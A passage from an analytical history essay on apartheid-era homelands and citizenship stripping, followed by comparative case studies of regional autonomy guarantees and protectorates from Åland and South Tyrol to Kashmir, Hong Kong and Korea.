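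The 1970 Act expressly kept Black people South African citizens, although the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *TRC Final Report* says it denied them South African nationality. They lost their citizenship later, through separate laws that declared individual homelands independent. The 1970 Act made this much easier because it had already linked each person to a homeland.

A 1971 law allowed the government to turn territorial authorities into legislatures and then into self-governing territories. Four of the ten homelands went on to independence:

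| Homeland | Independence | Area (km²) | Population, 1980 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transkei | 26 October 1976 | 43,798 | 2.32 million | 53 |
| Bophuthatswana | 6 December 1977 | 44,109 | 1.32 million | 30 |
| Venda | 13 September 1979 | 7,410 | 0.32 million | 43 |
| Ciskei | 4 December 1981 | 9,000 | 0.68 million | 75 |

Stephen Tshwete, the anti-apartheid organizer who brought the 1987 case, became a foreigner on the day Ciskei became independent. He came from Springs, near Johannesburg, and lived in a settlement near East London, outside Ciskei's borders. A general exemption let Ciskeians live in South Africa without permits, but officials withdrew it from Tshwete in November 1984. They said he now needed a permit to live in his home and a visa to return if he left the country.

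Officials had tried to take away Tshwete's home as well as his nationality. Justice Joubert of the Supreme Court said that the law had made people like Tshwete aliens, so they had lost more than their political rights. He added that under South African common law, the right to live somewhere permanently did not depend on citizenship.

No country except South Africa recognized the four new states, as Joubert acknowledged in Ciskei's case. The UN General Assembly rejected Transkei's independence on the day it began, and *Contextualising Apartheid at the End of Empire* says the UN widely regarded the scheme as a farce. South Africa wanted international agreement that Africans had achieved self-determination. The lack of recognition denied it that agreement, though it did not restore anyone's rights at the time. In 1978, Transkei broke off relations with South Africa, the only government that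 recognized it, over a land dispute, but it still needed South African money.

### Workers without a right to stay

The white economy depended on the people these laws were turning into foreigners. *The Significance of the Tomlinson Report*, by the economist D. Hobart Houghton, gives figures for 1951. Of South Africa's 8.5 million Africans, about 3.6 million lived in the reserves, 2.6 million on white-owned farms and 2.3 million in towns. Nearly 500,000 men from the reserves were away working in industrial areas at any one time, and the average man divided his time almost equally between industry and farming. This suited employers, who could house a worker alone in a hostel while his family lived on what they grew and what he sent home.

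Transkei, for example, controlled little of this income. A hostile 1967 article on South African History Online reports that 80,000 of Transkei's adult men, who numbered at most 300,000, worked in the gold mines in an average year. Together with other migrants, they sent home £4.5 million a year. The South African government provided £6.5 million of Transkei's £8 million budget for 1964–65 and spent another £8 million on the salaries of its own officials there. Transkei's government raised the remaining £1.5 million of its budget from other sources, a third of what the migrants sent home.

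The subsidies were less generous than they may look, because Transkeians working in South Africa's mines helped produce the wealth that South Africa taxed. They had no vote there, so they could not influence how much of that money went back to Transkei. South Africa could also threaten to stop the subsidies, which gave it strong leverage over homeland leaders.

Pass laws controlled who could leave the reserves and for how long. Cultural Survival, an Indigenous rights organization, counts 12 million arrests under these laws from 1948 onwards, and says pass-law offenders at one point made up a third of the prison population. A bill debated in Hansard's *House of Assembly* (1978) would let officials treat Africans as "idle", and possibly remove them from the city, if they had been out of work for a total of 122 days in a year. One opposition member pointed out that a worker who lost his job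 because of an injury might then lose his home for being unemployed.

The government wanted Black labour but feared a large Black population in the cities. One solution was to recruit miners from abroad. *Beyond Pretrends (2026)* recounts how this arrangement broke down after a plane crash in April 1974 killed 74 Malawian miners on their way home. Malawi's president, Hastings Banda, suspended labour migration to South Africa, and the government let the mines recruit more Black South Africans instead. The paper suggests that this may have increased white support for far-right parties by raising fears of Black majority rule. If so, the mines' need for workers made some white voters more eager to deny those workers a permanent place.

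### Removals

The government also moved people to match the boundaries it had drawn. The best-known estimate is that the state forced 3.5 million people to move between 1960 and 1983. It comes from the Surplus People Project (2016), a research group that began documenting the removals in 1979 and surveyed affected households. Many of those moved were farm workers and tenants whom white farmers no longer needed. Others lived in "black spots", land that Africans legally owned in areas the government now considered white. Officials also expelled people from cities and moved communities when consolidating scattered reserves.

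Not all of these people went to homelands. Overcoming Apartheid's *Forced Removals* attributes more than 860,000 of the removals to the Group Areas Act, which segregated towns and also displaced Indian and Coloured (mixed-ancestry) South Africans. The total is uncertain. Some researchers give a similar figure for a period three years shorter, while the government admitted to almost two million relocations since 1960, according to South African History Online's *South Africa concedes that almost two million Black people have been relocated* (2012). Even the government's figure is larger than Bophuthatswana's population in 1980.

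Cultural Survival reports that the population of the reserves rose by 57% between 1960 and 1970. Natural growth of 3% a year would have raised it by only about 34%, so much of the difference was probably due to relocation. The new arrivals came to land already too crowded to support its residents.

### What viable homelands would have cost

The government knew this because in 1950 it had asked a group under Professor F. R. Tomlinson to plan the development of the reserves. The Tomlinson Commission's 18-volume report found that the reserves had 50% more livestock than the land could carry. At the current pace, restoring the soil would take more than 240 years, while experts thought the damage would become permanent within 20.

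Farms would need to be much larger to be viable, so about half of the people then farming would have to stop. The Commission wanted to create jobs for them in mines, factories and more than 100 new towns. It put the cost of the first ten years at £104 million, including £34 million for farming and £30 million for manufacturing and services. The total was about £3 a year for each person living in the reserves.

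Even if all this succeeded, the Commission expected the reserves to support only about 15 million of South Africa's 21 million Africans by 2000. The other 6.5 million would still live in the "European areas", where white people would be at most a third of the population. Houghton thought this undermined the case for separation. If Africans in the reserves deserved full opportunities, he asked, how could the state deny them to Africans whose labour was making the white areas rich?

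Some planners hoped to gain more land by absorbing three neighbouring British protectorates, Bechuanaland, Basutoland and Swaziland, but Britain never handed them over. A dispatch from the period, put online by the Institute of Current World Affairs (2015), reports the view that the existing reserves could not house, feed and employ 8.5 million people without the protectorates.

The government accepted the Commission's conclusion but considered the proposed spending excessive. According to Houghton, it also rejected three essential parts of the plan: individual land ownership for Africans, private white investment inside the reserves, and a separate corporation to run the development programme. Lang (1958), in *Tragic South Africa*, likewise reported that the government had endorsed separate development without accepting the detailed recommendations. The government then used the reserves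 to justify denying Africans rights elsewhere, without first developing them enough for most Africans to earn a living there.

### The case for separate development

Officials called the policy "separate development" and presented it as self-determination. The Tomlinson Commission argued that white South Africans would never give up their separate identity, and that sharing a state would only increase hostility. It compared its plan to the partition of India. Houghton knew of many supporters who sincerely believed that Africans could escape discrimination only in a country of their own.

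By 1978, Connie Mulder was the responsible minister. In a newspaper report from the time, Papers Past's *S.A. better for blacks than U.S*, he called the homelands "plural democracies" and boasted that they had produced Black prime ministers, while the highest post held by a Black American was ambassador to the UN. He told parliament that he saw South Africa and the homelands as a family of nations, rather like the Commonwealth. The comparison with decolonization had some force, since many countries that became independent in these years were also small and poor.

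Mulder denied that South Africa was forcing independence on anyone, because a homeland's legislature had to agree first. Six of the ten homelands refused, so their governments had a real choice. But chiefs held half the seats in Transkei's parliament, and its agreement took away the South African citizenship of people who had never lived there. One opposition member complained in Hansard's *House of Assembly* (1976) that they would lose it "without any act of free will on their part". The earlier planning had the same weakness. A 1956 critique on South African History Online pointed out that the Tomlinson Commission had treated white attitudes as fixed and given far less weight to what Africans wanted.

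The division of land was also very unequal. If the reserves, 13% of the land, are counted as the Africans' share and the rest as everyone else's, each African had about a fourteenth as much land as each other South African. Most of the reserves lay in the wetter parts of the country and had fairly good farming potential, while much of the white area was arid. But better rainfall could not make up for a gap that large, and nearly all the mines, ports and main cities were in the white area.

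The policy's treatment of people who wanted to stay outside the homelands is even harder to defend. Mulder's 1978 bill put citizenship above birthplace, so children born in South Africa to Transkeian parents after independence would not inherit their parents' right to live in South African cities. He asked why this was controversial, when a Frenchman born abroad was still French. He also compared Black residents to foreigners with work permits and accused his critics of discriminating against Black people by caring so little about their citizenship.

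The comparison with French citizenship fails because South Africa created Transkeian citizenship itself, imposed it on its own citizens, and then cited it as the reason they were foreigners. In early 1978, Mulder told parliament that the final goal was to have no Black South African citizens. Papers Past's *S. Africa being 'redivided'* reports that he later tried to calm the resulting anger by suggesting that white people would also give up South African citizenship and that their country would take a new name. White people would still have kept their homes, their vote and most of the land.

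### Telling a refuge from a pretext

A reserve becomes a means of dispossession when a government uses it to cancel people's claims outside it. One way to check for this is to look at what happens to a person who never enters the reserve. Tshwete did not move when Ciskei became independent, but he lost his nationality, and officials then threatened his right to stay in his home. He would have been no better off even if South Africa had paid for everything the Tomlinson Commission recommended and doubled the size of Ciskei.

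In Nunavut, the Inuit also gave up claims to land outside their own, but by negotiated agreement. The agreement settled a dispute over land, and Canada did not use Nunavut's existence to deny Inuit other rights. An Inuk living in Ottawa kept the same vote and the same right to live there as any other Canadian.

Passing the test does not make a reserve fair in other ways. The Great Sioux Reservation shrank because the United States took land inside it, and a reserve can be too poor to live on even if its residents are free to leave. But a government that offers people a territory and leaves their rights elsewhere intact has much less to gain from a sham offer, because the people can turn it down.

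### Reincorporation and its limits

South Africa began to reverse the citizenship laws before apartheid ended. A 1986 law (text from the Legal Assistance Centre) let some people regain South African citizenship if they had lived permanently in the republic since losing it, which excluded most people in the independent homelands. In 1991, Parliament repealed the 1913 and 1936 land laws, and it restored citizenship more fully from 1 January 1994.

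The four independent homelands became part of South Africa again on 27 April 1994, during the country's first election open to all races. The other six, which had never legally left, ceased to exist as separate territories the same day. Bophuthatswana's president, Lucas Mangope, had resisted reincorporation, but he had no country other than South Africa to turn to for support. The South African army had put him back in power after a coup in 1988, but South Africa removed him when strikes and a mutiny broke out in March 1994.

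Reincorporation restored people's legal rights much faster than it changed where they lived. Many former homeland areas still have fewer jobs and more poverty than the rest of South Africa, and many residents hold land under customary arrangements without individual title. In a 2019 study of the long-term effects of resettlement, the economist Martin Abel used data from *Surplus People Project Survey 1980-1981* (Platzky and Walker, 2016) and found that people living near former resettlement camps expressed more trust in others, including members of other ethnic groups. This may be because people who had suffered the same treatment learned to rely on each other.

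South Africans can claim back land, or compensation for it, if they or their ancestors lost it through racially discriminatory laws or practices after 19 June 1913, when the Natives Land Act came into force. The date is easy to apply, but it excludes most of the land that colonial governments and settlers took earlier. As with Brazil's disputed 1988 cut-off, a people's legal claim can depend on when they lost their land.

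## Which guarantees of regional autonomy lasted, and which collapsed?

The people of an autonomous region usually live there already and want to govern themselves, and the state agrees because it wants to keep the land. Åland's autonomy under such an arrangement has lasted more than a century, while Eritrea's lasted ten years.

Five factors might explain why some guarantees lasted and others collapsed: whether the central state can change the terms alone, whether an outside power supports the guarantee, who controls revenue, who decides which newcomers can vote or own land, and how much the state needs the territory.

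| Region | Entrenchment | Outside guarantor | Revenue | Residence | State's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Åland (Finland), since 1922 | Åland's parliament must consent | League of Nations until 1946 | Mostly taxes that Finland collects and returns | Local status needed to vote or buy land freely | Controls sea approaches |
| South Tyrol (Italy), since 1948 | Constitutional law, but no local veto | Austria | About nine tenths of local taxes | Four years' residence to vote | Alpine border |
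| Eritrea (Ethiopia), 1952–1962 | UN resolution | UN, with no means of enforcement | Ethiopia collected customs duties | One nationality for the whole federation | Ethiopia's only coast |
| Kosovo (Serbia), 1974–1990 | Kosovo's assembly had to consent | None | Federal subsidies | No special control | National claim; votes in federal bodies |
| Jammu and Kashmir (India), 1950–2019 | Consent of an assembly that dissolved in 1957 | None | Heavy central grants | Only permanent residents could buy land | Disputed borders |
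| Hong Kong (China), from 1997 | China's legislature can amend and interpret the terms | Britain, by treaty | Keeps all its taxes | Own border, but the mainland issues settlement permits | Finance and political control |
| Greenland (Denmark), since 1979 | Danish statute | Denmark's allies | Danish grant of about half the budget | Danes may settle; nobody owns land privately | Arctic defence |

### Åland's two locks

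Åland is a Swedish-speaking archipelago between Finland and Sweden. Russia took it from Sweden along with Finland in 1809, and when Finland became independent in 1917, the islanders hoped to rejoin Sweden. Finland offered them autonomy in 1920, but they refused it. According to Aarhus University, Finland would not accept a binding vote by the islanders, while Sweden feared losing face at home if it took the dispute to the new League of Nations. Britain referred the dispute to the League in June 1920 because it feared the islanders would declare union with Sweden on their own.

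The League's Council gave Finland sovereignty a year later, on condition that Finland protected the islands' language and customs. Under its resolution, reproduced on the website Tamil Nation, the Council would see that the guarantees were enforced, and would write them itself if Finland and Sweden could not agree on them. Sweden also gained some security from a separate treaty that kept the islands unfortified and neutral. The *Convention respecting the Non-Fortification and Neutralisation of the Aaland Islands* (1922), as published by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO, names ten parties, including Germany, France and Britain but not Soviet Russia.

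Spiliopoulou (2025) notes that people use "international guarantees" to mean both the rights protected and the process for protecting them. Under that process, Åland's parliament could send complaints to the League's Council through the Finnish government. The process disappeared with the League in 1946, and the UN did not take it over. It had not worked especially well before then either. Jansson (2020), in *The implementation of an international Decision at the Local Level*, finds that Åland's autonomy only later became the fairly smooth system it is today.

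The rights survived because Finland had also put them into its own law. Åland Living's *Autonomy and demilitarisation* explains that Finland can amend the Autonomy Act only by the procedure for changing its constitution, and only if Åland's parliament agrees. Both parliaments have used this procedure, including for the amendments in *Lag om ändring av självstyrelselagen för Åland* (2004), published in Åland's statute series, Ålands författningssamling. They also replaced the whole act in 1951 and 1991 because the older versions had become inadequate. Entrenchment therefore still let either side propose changes, provided the other agreed to them.

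The current law, translated in Finlex's *Act on the Autonomy of Åland* (2021), also protects the islands from a change of population. Anyone with the right to live in Finland can move to Åland, but only people with the "right of domicile" can vote for its parliament or buy land without restriction. Children inherit this right from a parent, and other Finnish citizens can apply for it after living there for five years if they speak adequate Swedish. Åland Living's *The Right of Domicile* adds that people lose it after more than five years away. A sudden influx of people therefore could not take over the islands' government, whereas in Nunavut any resident can vote.

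Åland has less control over money. Finland collects most of the taxes, then returns the income taxes and corporation tax raised on the islands, along with 0.47% of certain other state revenue. A joint body helps settle the amounts. Finland's government and Åland's parliament each choose two members, and Finland's president appoints a chairman with the agreement of the speaker of Åland's parliament. The body can act only when all its members are present.

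Finland's president can annul an Åland law within four months, after consulting the Supreme Court, but only if the law exceeds the islands' powers or affects Finland's security. A treaty that conflicts with the Autonomy Act applies in Åland only if two thirds of those voting in the Åland parliament approve.

Åland lies across the sea routes to Stockholm and the northern Baltic, so it has always had military value. Finland sent troops there during the Second World War, despite the treaty, and withdrew them afterwards without ending the autonomy. When Finland joined NATO in 2023, it kept the islands demilitarized. Neutrality may have helped the autonomy last by giving Finland less reason to govern the islands as a frontier post. Finland also has a Swedish-speaking minority, about 5% of the population, whose language has equal status in the constitution. Breaking the promise would therefore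 have been politically damaging in Finland even without the League.

In June 2026 Finland's justice ministry released *Ahvenanmaan itsehallintolain uudistaminen* (2026), a working group's draft of a new Autonomy Act. The draft would keep the broad outline of the present division of powers, return some powers to the Finnish parliament, and give Åland more say in international and EU matters. Åland's parliament would have to approve it.

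### South Tyrol's second settlement

Italy took South Tyrol, a mostly German-speaking Alpine province, from Austria after the First World War. Mussolini's government banned German schools and brought in Italian workers. In September 1946, the Austrian and Italian foreign ministers agreed that the province would have German-language schooling and its own legislative and executive powers. The Allies attached the agreement to Italy's peace treaty.

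The guarantee nearly failed at the start. In 1948 Italy gave most of the promised powers to a larger region that combined South Tyrol with Italian-speaking Trentino, so Italian speakers had a majority in the regional parliament. This boundary let Italy claim to have granted autonomy while preventing German speakers from controlling the region.

Austria took its dispute with Italy over South Tyrol to the UN in 1960, and the General Assembly twice urged the two countries to negotiate. The resolutions gave Austria a reason to keep pressing and made it harder for Italy to call the matter purely internal. South Tyrolean militants blew up dozens of electricity pylons in a single night in June 1961. Italy also put pressure on Austria, blocking its talks with the European Economic Community in 1967.

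In 1969 Italy and Austria agreed on a package of 137 measures, and in 1972 a new statute moved most of the region's powers to the province of South Tyrol. Italy took another twenty years to carry out the package, and Austria declared the dispute over only in 1992, after Italy had passed the last measure. Austria's wait was probably the most valuable part of the bargain, because Italy had to deliver before it received what it wanted, and Austria, unlike the League, was still there to check.

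South Tyrol now keeps about nine tenths of the taxes raised there and divides most public jobs among its language groups in proportion to their numbers. Its autonomy statute has constitutional rank, so an ordinary law cannot override it, but Italy's parliament can amend it without the province's consent. Court rulings after a national constitutional reform in 2001 narrowed some of the province's powers. In October 2025 the Italian cabinet approved a bill to restore them, which would have to pass each house of parliament twice.

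*Nationalism, Secessionism, and Autonomy*, a comparison of regions in liberal democracies, argues that this kind of continual adjustment weakens secessionism. It contrasts South Tyrol and Flanders, where autonomy kept changing, with Catalonia and Scotland, where it stayed much the same for long periods. In *Peace through Self-Determination*, Schulte also uses South Tyrol as a case study and finds that bargaining tends to succeed when it includes non-nationalist parties and international organizations. Both accounts fit South Tyrol, though its prosperity would also have made violence less attractive.

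### Eritrea loses its autonomy one power at a time

Eritrea had the most explicit international guarantee. It was an Italian colony until Britain occupied it in 1941. After the great powers failed to agree on its future, the UN General Assembly voted in December 1950 to join it to Ethiopia as an autonomous unit with its own parliament, courts and police. A UN commissioner helped Eritreans write a constitution, and the federation began in September 1952. The commissioner's legal advisers concluded that only the General Assembly could amend the terms, and that it could take up the matter if Ethiopia broke them.

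They did not say who would report a violation. The UN left no observers in Eritrea and no court to hear complaints, and Emperor Haile Selassie's representative there began interfering in its government almost immediately. Ethiopia collected the customs duties on which Eritrea's budget depended, and Eritrean politicians complained that it withheld much of their share. Over the next few years, the authorities suppressed parties and newspapers, replaced Eritrea's official languages with Amharic and removed its flag. In November 1962, with Ethiopian troops in the capital, the Eritrean assembly accepted its own abolition. Accounts differ on whether its members formally voted.

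The General Assembly did nothing. Ethiopia had a strong reason to want full control, since its only coastline was in Eritrea. The United States might have objected, but it had a communications base near the Eritrean capital and was arming Ethiopia. Little autonomy remained by the time of the formal annexation. Eritrean rebels had begun fighting in 1961. They won thirty years later, and Eritrea became independent in 1993 after a referendum.

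### Consent by force in Kosovo

Yugoslavia's 1974 constitution made Kosovo a province of Serbia but guaranteed it a government, courts and a seat in the federal presidency. Serbia could not change its own constitution in ways that affected Kosovo unless Kosovo's assembly agreed. On paper, Kosovo's autonomy was as strongly protected as Åland's.

The Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević got around the requirement for Kosovo's consent by obtaining it under duress. In March 1989, with tanks in the streets and police inside the building, Kosovo's assembly accepted amendments that gave Serbia control of Kosovo's police and courts. Serbia dissolved the assembly the next year, after its Albanian members had declared Kosovo a separate republic, but kept Kosovo's seat in the eight-member federal presidency. The presidency was supposed to restrain Milošević, but he could then count on the votes of Serbia,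 Kosovo, Vojvodina and Montenegro, which made up half the total.

Siroky and Cuffe's *Lost Autonomy, Nationalism and Separatism* describes how Belgrade then took over state companies, closed Albanian-language public media and replaced textbooks. Albanians first responded with peaceful resistance, using leaders and organizations they had developed under autonomy. A more radical group, the Kosovo Liberation Army, gained support as negotiations failed. Serbia lost control of the province after NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999. Kosovo declared independence in 2008, but Serbia still does not recognize it.

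### A missing assembly in Kashmir

Jammu and Kashmir's ruler joined India in 1947 but handed over only defence, foreign affairs and communications. Article 370 of India's constitution required the state's agreement before India could take on other powers there. The president could end the arrangement only on the recommendation of the state's constituent assembly, which dissolved in 1957 after writing the state's constitution. Many Kashmiris thought this made Article 370 permanent, because the only body that could approve its repeal no longer existed.

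India had already taken away much of the guaranteed autonomy by then. It had removed and jailed the state's popular prime minister, Sheikh Abdullah, in 1953, and later state governments consented to successive presidential orders until most of the Indian constitution applied to the state. Control of residence lasted longest. The state decided who was a permanent resident, and outsiders could not buy land or compete for government jobs.

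In August 2019 India's government ended what remained of Jammu and Kashmir's autonomy in two days. The constitution required a recommendation from the state's constituent assembly, which a presidential order reinterpreted to mean its legislative assembly. The state had no sitting legislature because Delhi was ruling it directly, so the national parliament gave the recommendation instead. A governor appointed by Delhi gave the state's agreement to the order. The government also cut phone and internet services, detained local politicians, and split the state into two territories under closer central control. Rules introduced in 2020 let people who had lived there for 15 years qualify as local residents, and India opened much of the land market to outsiders.

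The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the change in December 2023. It found that the government had used an improper method to reinterpret the article, but held that this did not matter. The judges said Article 370 was temporary and that the president had been able to end it alone since the dissolution of the constituent assembly, whose consent had previously been required.

India's government argued that Article 370 had encouraged separatism and denied people in the state, including women who married outsiders, the ordinary rights of other Indians. A Pakistani-backed insurgency had been under way since 1989. But four years before the repeal, *Territorial Autonomy in the Shadow of Conflict* (Cederman, Hug and colleagues, 2015) had listed Kashmir, along with Eritrea and Kosovo, among the places where withdrawing autonomy helped to cause conflict.

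### Hong Kong's fifty years

Britain and China agreed in 1984 that Hong Kong would return to China in 1997 and keep its legal and economic system for fifty years. They registered the agreement with the UN as a treaty but did not provide for a court or arbitrator to settle disputes. China wrote the promises into the Basic Law, a Chinese statute that serves as Hong Kong's constitution. China's legislature can amend the Basic Law, and the legislature's standing committee has the final say on what it means.

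The guarantee had this flaw from the beginning, so it depended on Beijing's restraint. That restraint lasted longest where Hong Kong's economy was useful to China. Hong Kong has its own currency, customs border and taxes, and sends no revenue to Beijing. After half a million people marched against a local security bill in 2003, the Hong Kong government withdrew it.

China took the decisive step on 30 June 2020, when its standing committee wrote a national security law for Hong Kong and added it to an annex of the Basic Law without a vote in Hong Kong's legislature. This followed a year of mass protests, sometimes violent, that had begun over extradition to the mainland. In 2021 China cut the number of directly elected seats from 35 out of 70 to 20 out of 90 and required officials to vet every candidate. The new legislature unanimously passed a second security law in March 2024, but by then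 local consent meant very little.

Chinese officials said the 2020 law restored order, and that Hong Kong had failed for 23 years to pass the security legislation the Basic Law required. Britain called the law a breach of the treaty and offered many Hong Kong residents a route to citizenship, but it could not make China repeal the law. Hong Kong had also become less important to China. Its economy was about 18% the size of the mainland's in 1997 and about 2% by the 2020s. China still gained from Hong Kong's financial markets, but a loss of foreign confidence would hurt China much less than in 1997.

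### Greenland's threat from outside

Greenland gained home rule from Denmark in 1979 and wider powers in 2009. Its 57,000 people control their own minerals. Under the 2009 law, independence would require a vote in Greenland and the approval of Denmark's parliament. The law is an ordinary statute that Denmark's parliament could amend, but the main threat to Greenland's autonomy in recent years has come from the United States, Denmark's most powerful ally.

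President Donald Trump proposed buying Greenland in 2019, and in January 2025 he refused to rule out taking it by force. A poll that month found 85% of Greenlanders against joining the United States. In January 2026 he announced tariffs on eight European countries that had supported Denmark, several of which had sent soldiers to the island. Greenland's prime minister, Jens-Frederik Nielsen, said that if his people had to choose then, they would choose Denmark. On 21 January Trump ruled out force and dropped the tariffs after announcing a "framework" for a deal with NATO's secretary general. The American, Danish and Greenlandic governments began talks.

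A 1951 treaty gives the United States extensive rights to use Greenland for defence, and it operates a base in the northwest. This weakens the military case for annexation, because ownership would add little. The United States could still have an incentive to seek exclusive control of minerals or to acquire territory for its own sake. Greenland's resistance has depended on the willingness of Denmark and other European states to make sacrifices on its behalf. The Danish grant also makes full independence expensive, and a richer country could offer to replace the grant.

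### Comparing the cases

Control of revenue does not separate the guarantees that lasted from those that failed. Hong Kong had more financial independence than Åland and still lost much of its political autonomy. Kashmir also lost its autonomy, even though it controlled who could settle there, which for decades prevented outsiders from changing its population.

Entrenchment was more useful, but only where the central government could not choose, intimidate or replace the people whose consent it needed. Åland's parliament has remained free to refuse changes to its autonomy. Serbia coerced Kosovo's assembly, India acted in place of Kashmir's assembly, and China changed the rules for electing Hong Kong's legislature before that legislature passed the 2024 law. Outside support helped when the guarantor had a lasting interest and something to withhold, as Austria did in South Tyrol. The UN had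 neither in Eritrea, and Britain had too little to withhold from China over Hong Kong.

These differences are hard to separate from the state's own motives. Ethiopia wanted a coastline and India wanted control of a disputed frontier, whereas Finland had little to gain from ruling 30,000 islanders more closely. All seven cases are famous, so they may not be typical.

### Losing autonomy and rebellion

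Siroky and Cuffe examined 324 ethnic groups in about 100 countries every five years from 1960 to 2000, yielding 1,198 observations. Earlier research had usually compared autonomous groups with all others. Siroky and Cuffe separated groups that had never had autonomy from groups that had lost it, because a group that has lost autonomy has both a fresh grievance and experienced leaders. They counted autonomy only if it worked in practice, so they classified Tibet, which China officially calls autonomous, as having lost it in 1949.

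Before any adjustment, groups that had lost autonomy were 75% more likely to have a separatist movement than groups that still had it. In the full model, which accounts for factors such as geographical concentration and foreign support, their odds were about 6.7 times as high, though this estimate is imprecise (95% range roughly 2 to 20). Results differ between models on whether autonomous groups are more separatist than groups that never had autonomy.

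Cederman and colleagues studied 136 outbreaks of civil war over territory between 1946 and 2009, using data that cover more than 23,000 group-years (a group-year is one ethnic group observed for one year). Groups with neither autonomy nor a share in the national government started 9.5 wars per 1,000 group-years, compared with 4.5 for groups with autonomy alone and 1.6 for groups with a share in the national government. If these rates stayed constant for 50 years, about 38% of groups with neither would start at least one war, compared with 20% of those with autonomy alone.

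Autonomy cut the odds of war by about three quarters among groups that had not yet fought the state. Among groups that had, the reduction was only about 28%, too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. A share in the national government still cut the odds by nearly 80% after a war. The researchers suggest that leaders with posts in the capital have a stake in the state and can block laws that would harm their region.

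In the two years after a group lost autonomy, its odds of starting a war were about six times as high as they would otherwise have been. Germann and Sambanis likewise find that lost autonomy is associated with peaceful separatist demands, and recent losses with escalation to violence.

### Why autonomous regions were risky to begin with

States often offer autonomy to groups that already seem likely to rebel, so autonomy can look harmful even when it reduces the risk of war. If autonomy halved a restless group's annual risk of war from 2% to 1%, that group would still be twice as likely to fight as a quieter group without autonomy whose risk was 0.5%. If governments instead refuse autonomy to the groups they fear most, autonomy can look more effective than it is.

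Cederman and colleagues tried to correct for this by using colonial history. Britain often governed through local rulers, while France preferred central control. Large ethnic groups in former British colonies were therefore more likely to have autonomy than those in former French ones, for reasons that should have little to do with the groups' later readiness to fight. In a simple analysis of these countries, autonomy had a small effect that could have been due to chance. After the correction, the estimated effect was more than six times as large and showed a clear reduction in conflict.

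This suggests that simple comparisons understate the benefits of autonomy, but the correction is unreliable. The colonial pattern predicts autonomy only weakly, and British rule may have affected large groups in other ways that made war more or less likely. The data were also too limited to separate groups with and without a history of fighting, a distinction that had made a large difference in the main analysis.

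Research on lost autonomy has a selection problem, because a state may revoke autonomy when it sees separatism growing. Siroky and Cuffe checked the order of events and compared groups with similar characteristics, and their result held. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out earlier unrest in every case. They call Kosovo, for example, relatively peaceful from 1974 to 1990, but Albanians held large protests there in 1981 to demand full republic status, and the crackdown killed several people. Revocation probably made separatism in Kosovo much stronger, though it did not create it.

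Autonomy can also shift violence to groups within the region instead of ending it. *Territorial Autonomy and the Tradeoff between Civil and Communal Violence* warns that these groups may fight over control of the new regional government and its money. Juon's *The Wrong Place at the Wrong Time* finds that when a country's political system is changing, autonomy makes ethnic groups more likely to mobilize, and makes violence more likely if the government refuses concessions.

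These studies count wars and separatist movements, not how long guarantees last. War and separatism are among the consequences a state may face for breaking its word, but that risk did not stop Ethiopia or Serbia. Both states faced these consequences and eventually lost the territory. Fear of rebellion also cannot explain why Finland has kept its promise to Åland, whose people have no army and are mostly exempt from military service.

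## What became of protectorates and protected rulers?

Unlike an autonomous region, which belongs to the state that guarantees it, a protectorate remains a separate country. Its ruler still governs at home but leaves defence and foreign affairs to a stronger state. The ruler can gain protection from enemies, and the protector can control a frontier without paying to govern it. But because the ruler has given up the right to deal with other powers, the protectorate has no lawful way to seek help elsewhere if the protector becomes the threat.

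### Korea, 1905–1910

In February 1904, two weeks after going to war with Russia, Japan signed an agreement guaranteeing Korea's independence and territory. Japanese troops were already in Seoul. By September 1905 Japan had won the war, and Russia, Britain and the United States had all accepted its dominance in Korea. That November, with Japanese soldiers around the palace, five of eight Korean ministers agreed to a treaty that made the country a protectorate, though Emperor Gojong never ratified it.

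Korea had a possible outside guarantor in the United States, which had promised in an 1882 treaty to use its "good offices" if another power treated Korea unjustly. Gojong appealed to President Theodore Roosevelt, who did nothing, and the United States soon closed its legation in Seoul. In 1907 Gojong secretly sent three envoys to the peace conference at The Hague, which refused to admit them because Japan now handled Korea's foreign relations.

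Japan responded to the mission by forcing Gojong to abdicate in favour of his son. A new agreement gave Japan's resident-general in Seoul control over laws and senior appointments, and Japan disbanded the Korean army. Many of the soldiers joined a rebellion in which Japanese forces killed more than 17,000 people, by Japan's own count. In August 1910 Korea's prime minister signed a treaty of annexation. Each agreement had weakened the Korean government, whose consent Japan needed for the next one, so by 1910 that consent meant no more than the Kosovo assembly's did in 1989.

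The annexation treaty also promised the imperial family titles and an income. Japan kept that promise until after its defeat in the Second World War, probably because supporting the family cost little and made the annexation look voluntary.

### Britain's three territories in southern Africa

Britain, the protector of Bechuanaland, Basutoland and Swaziland (now Botswana, Lesotho and Eswatini), mostly did not want their land for itself. The danger came from white-ruled neighbours and from Britain's willingness to hand the territories over to them.

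Britain declared a protectorate over Bechuanaland in 1885, mainly to keep open the road from the Cape to the interior, which ran between German territory and the Boer republics. Ten years later, Britain planned to transfer the protectorate to Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company. Three chiefs, Khama III, Sebele I and Bathoen I, travelled to London to object. Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary, at first told them to settle matters with the company. While he was on holiday, they toured Britain with a missionary, speaking to churches, temperance societies and chambers of commerce. Khama was a Christian who had banned alcohol in his country, and many of their listeners feared that the company would bring it back.

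In November 1895 Chamberlain let the chiefs keep their lands and internal authority under the Crown. In return they accepted a tax and gave up a strip of land for a railway. The settlement suited Britain because the railway secured the route north, the tax helped pay for the administration, and ministers avoided a quarrel with church-going voters. Most of the remaining land was dry and seemed worth little.

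The chiefs were also lucky that their opponent overreached. At the end of December, Rhodes's men used the railway strip as a base for the Jameson Raid, a failed invasion of the Transvaal. The scandal forced Rhodes to resign as the Cape's prime minister and ended his company's hopes of governing the protectorate.

Basutoland's earlier transfer to the Cape Colony had led to war. Britain annexed the territory in 1868 at the request of its king, Moshoeshoe, who was losing land to the Boers, and passed it to the Cape three years later. When the Cape ordered the Basotho to surrender their guns, they fought back, and the Cape could not defeat them. Britain resumed direct control in 1884. Basutoland was legally a colony, but its chiefs kept much of the authority that rulers had in a protectorate. Swaziland's kings had signed away rights to most of their country before it came under British control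 after the Boer War. A partition in 1907 left Swazis with little more than a third of the land.

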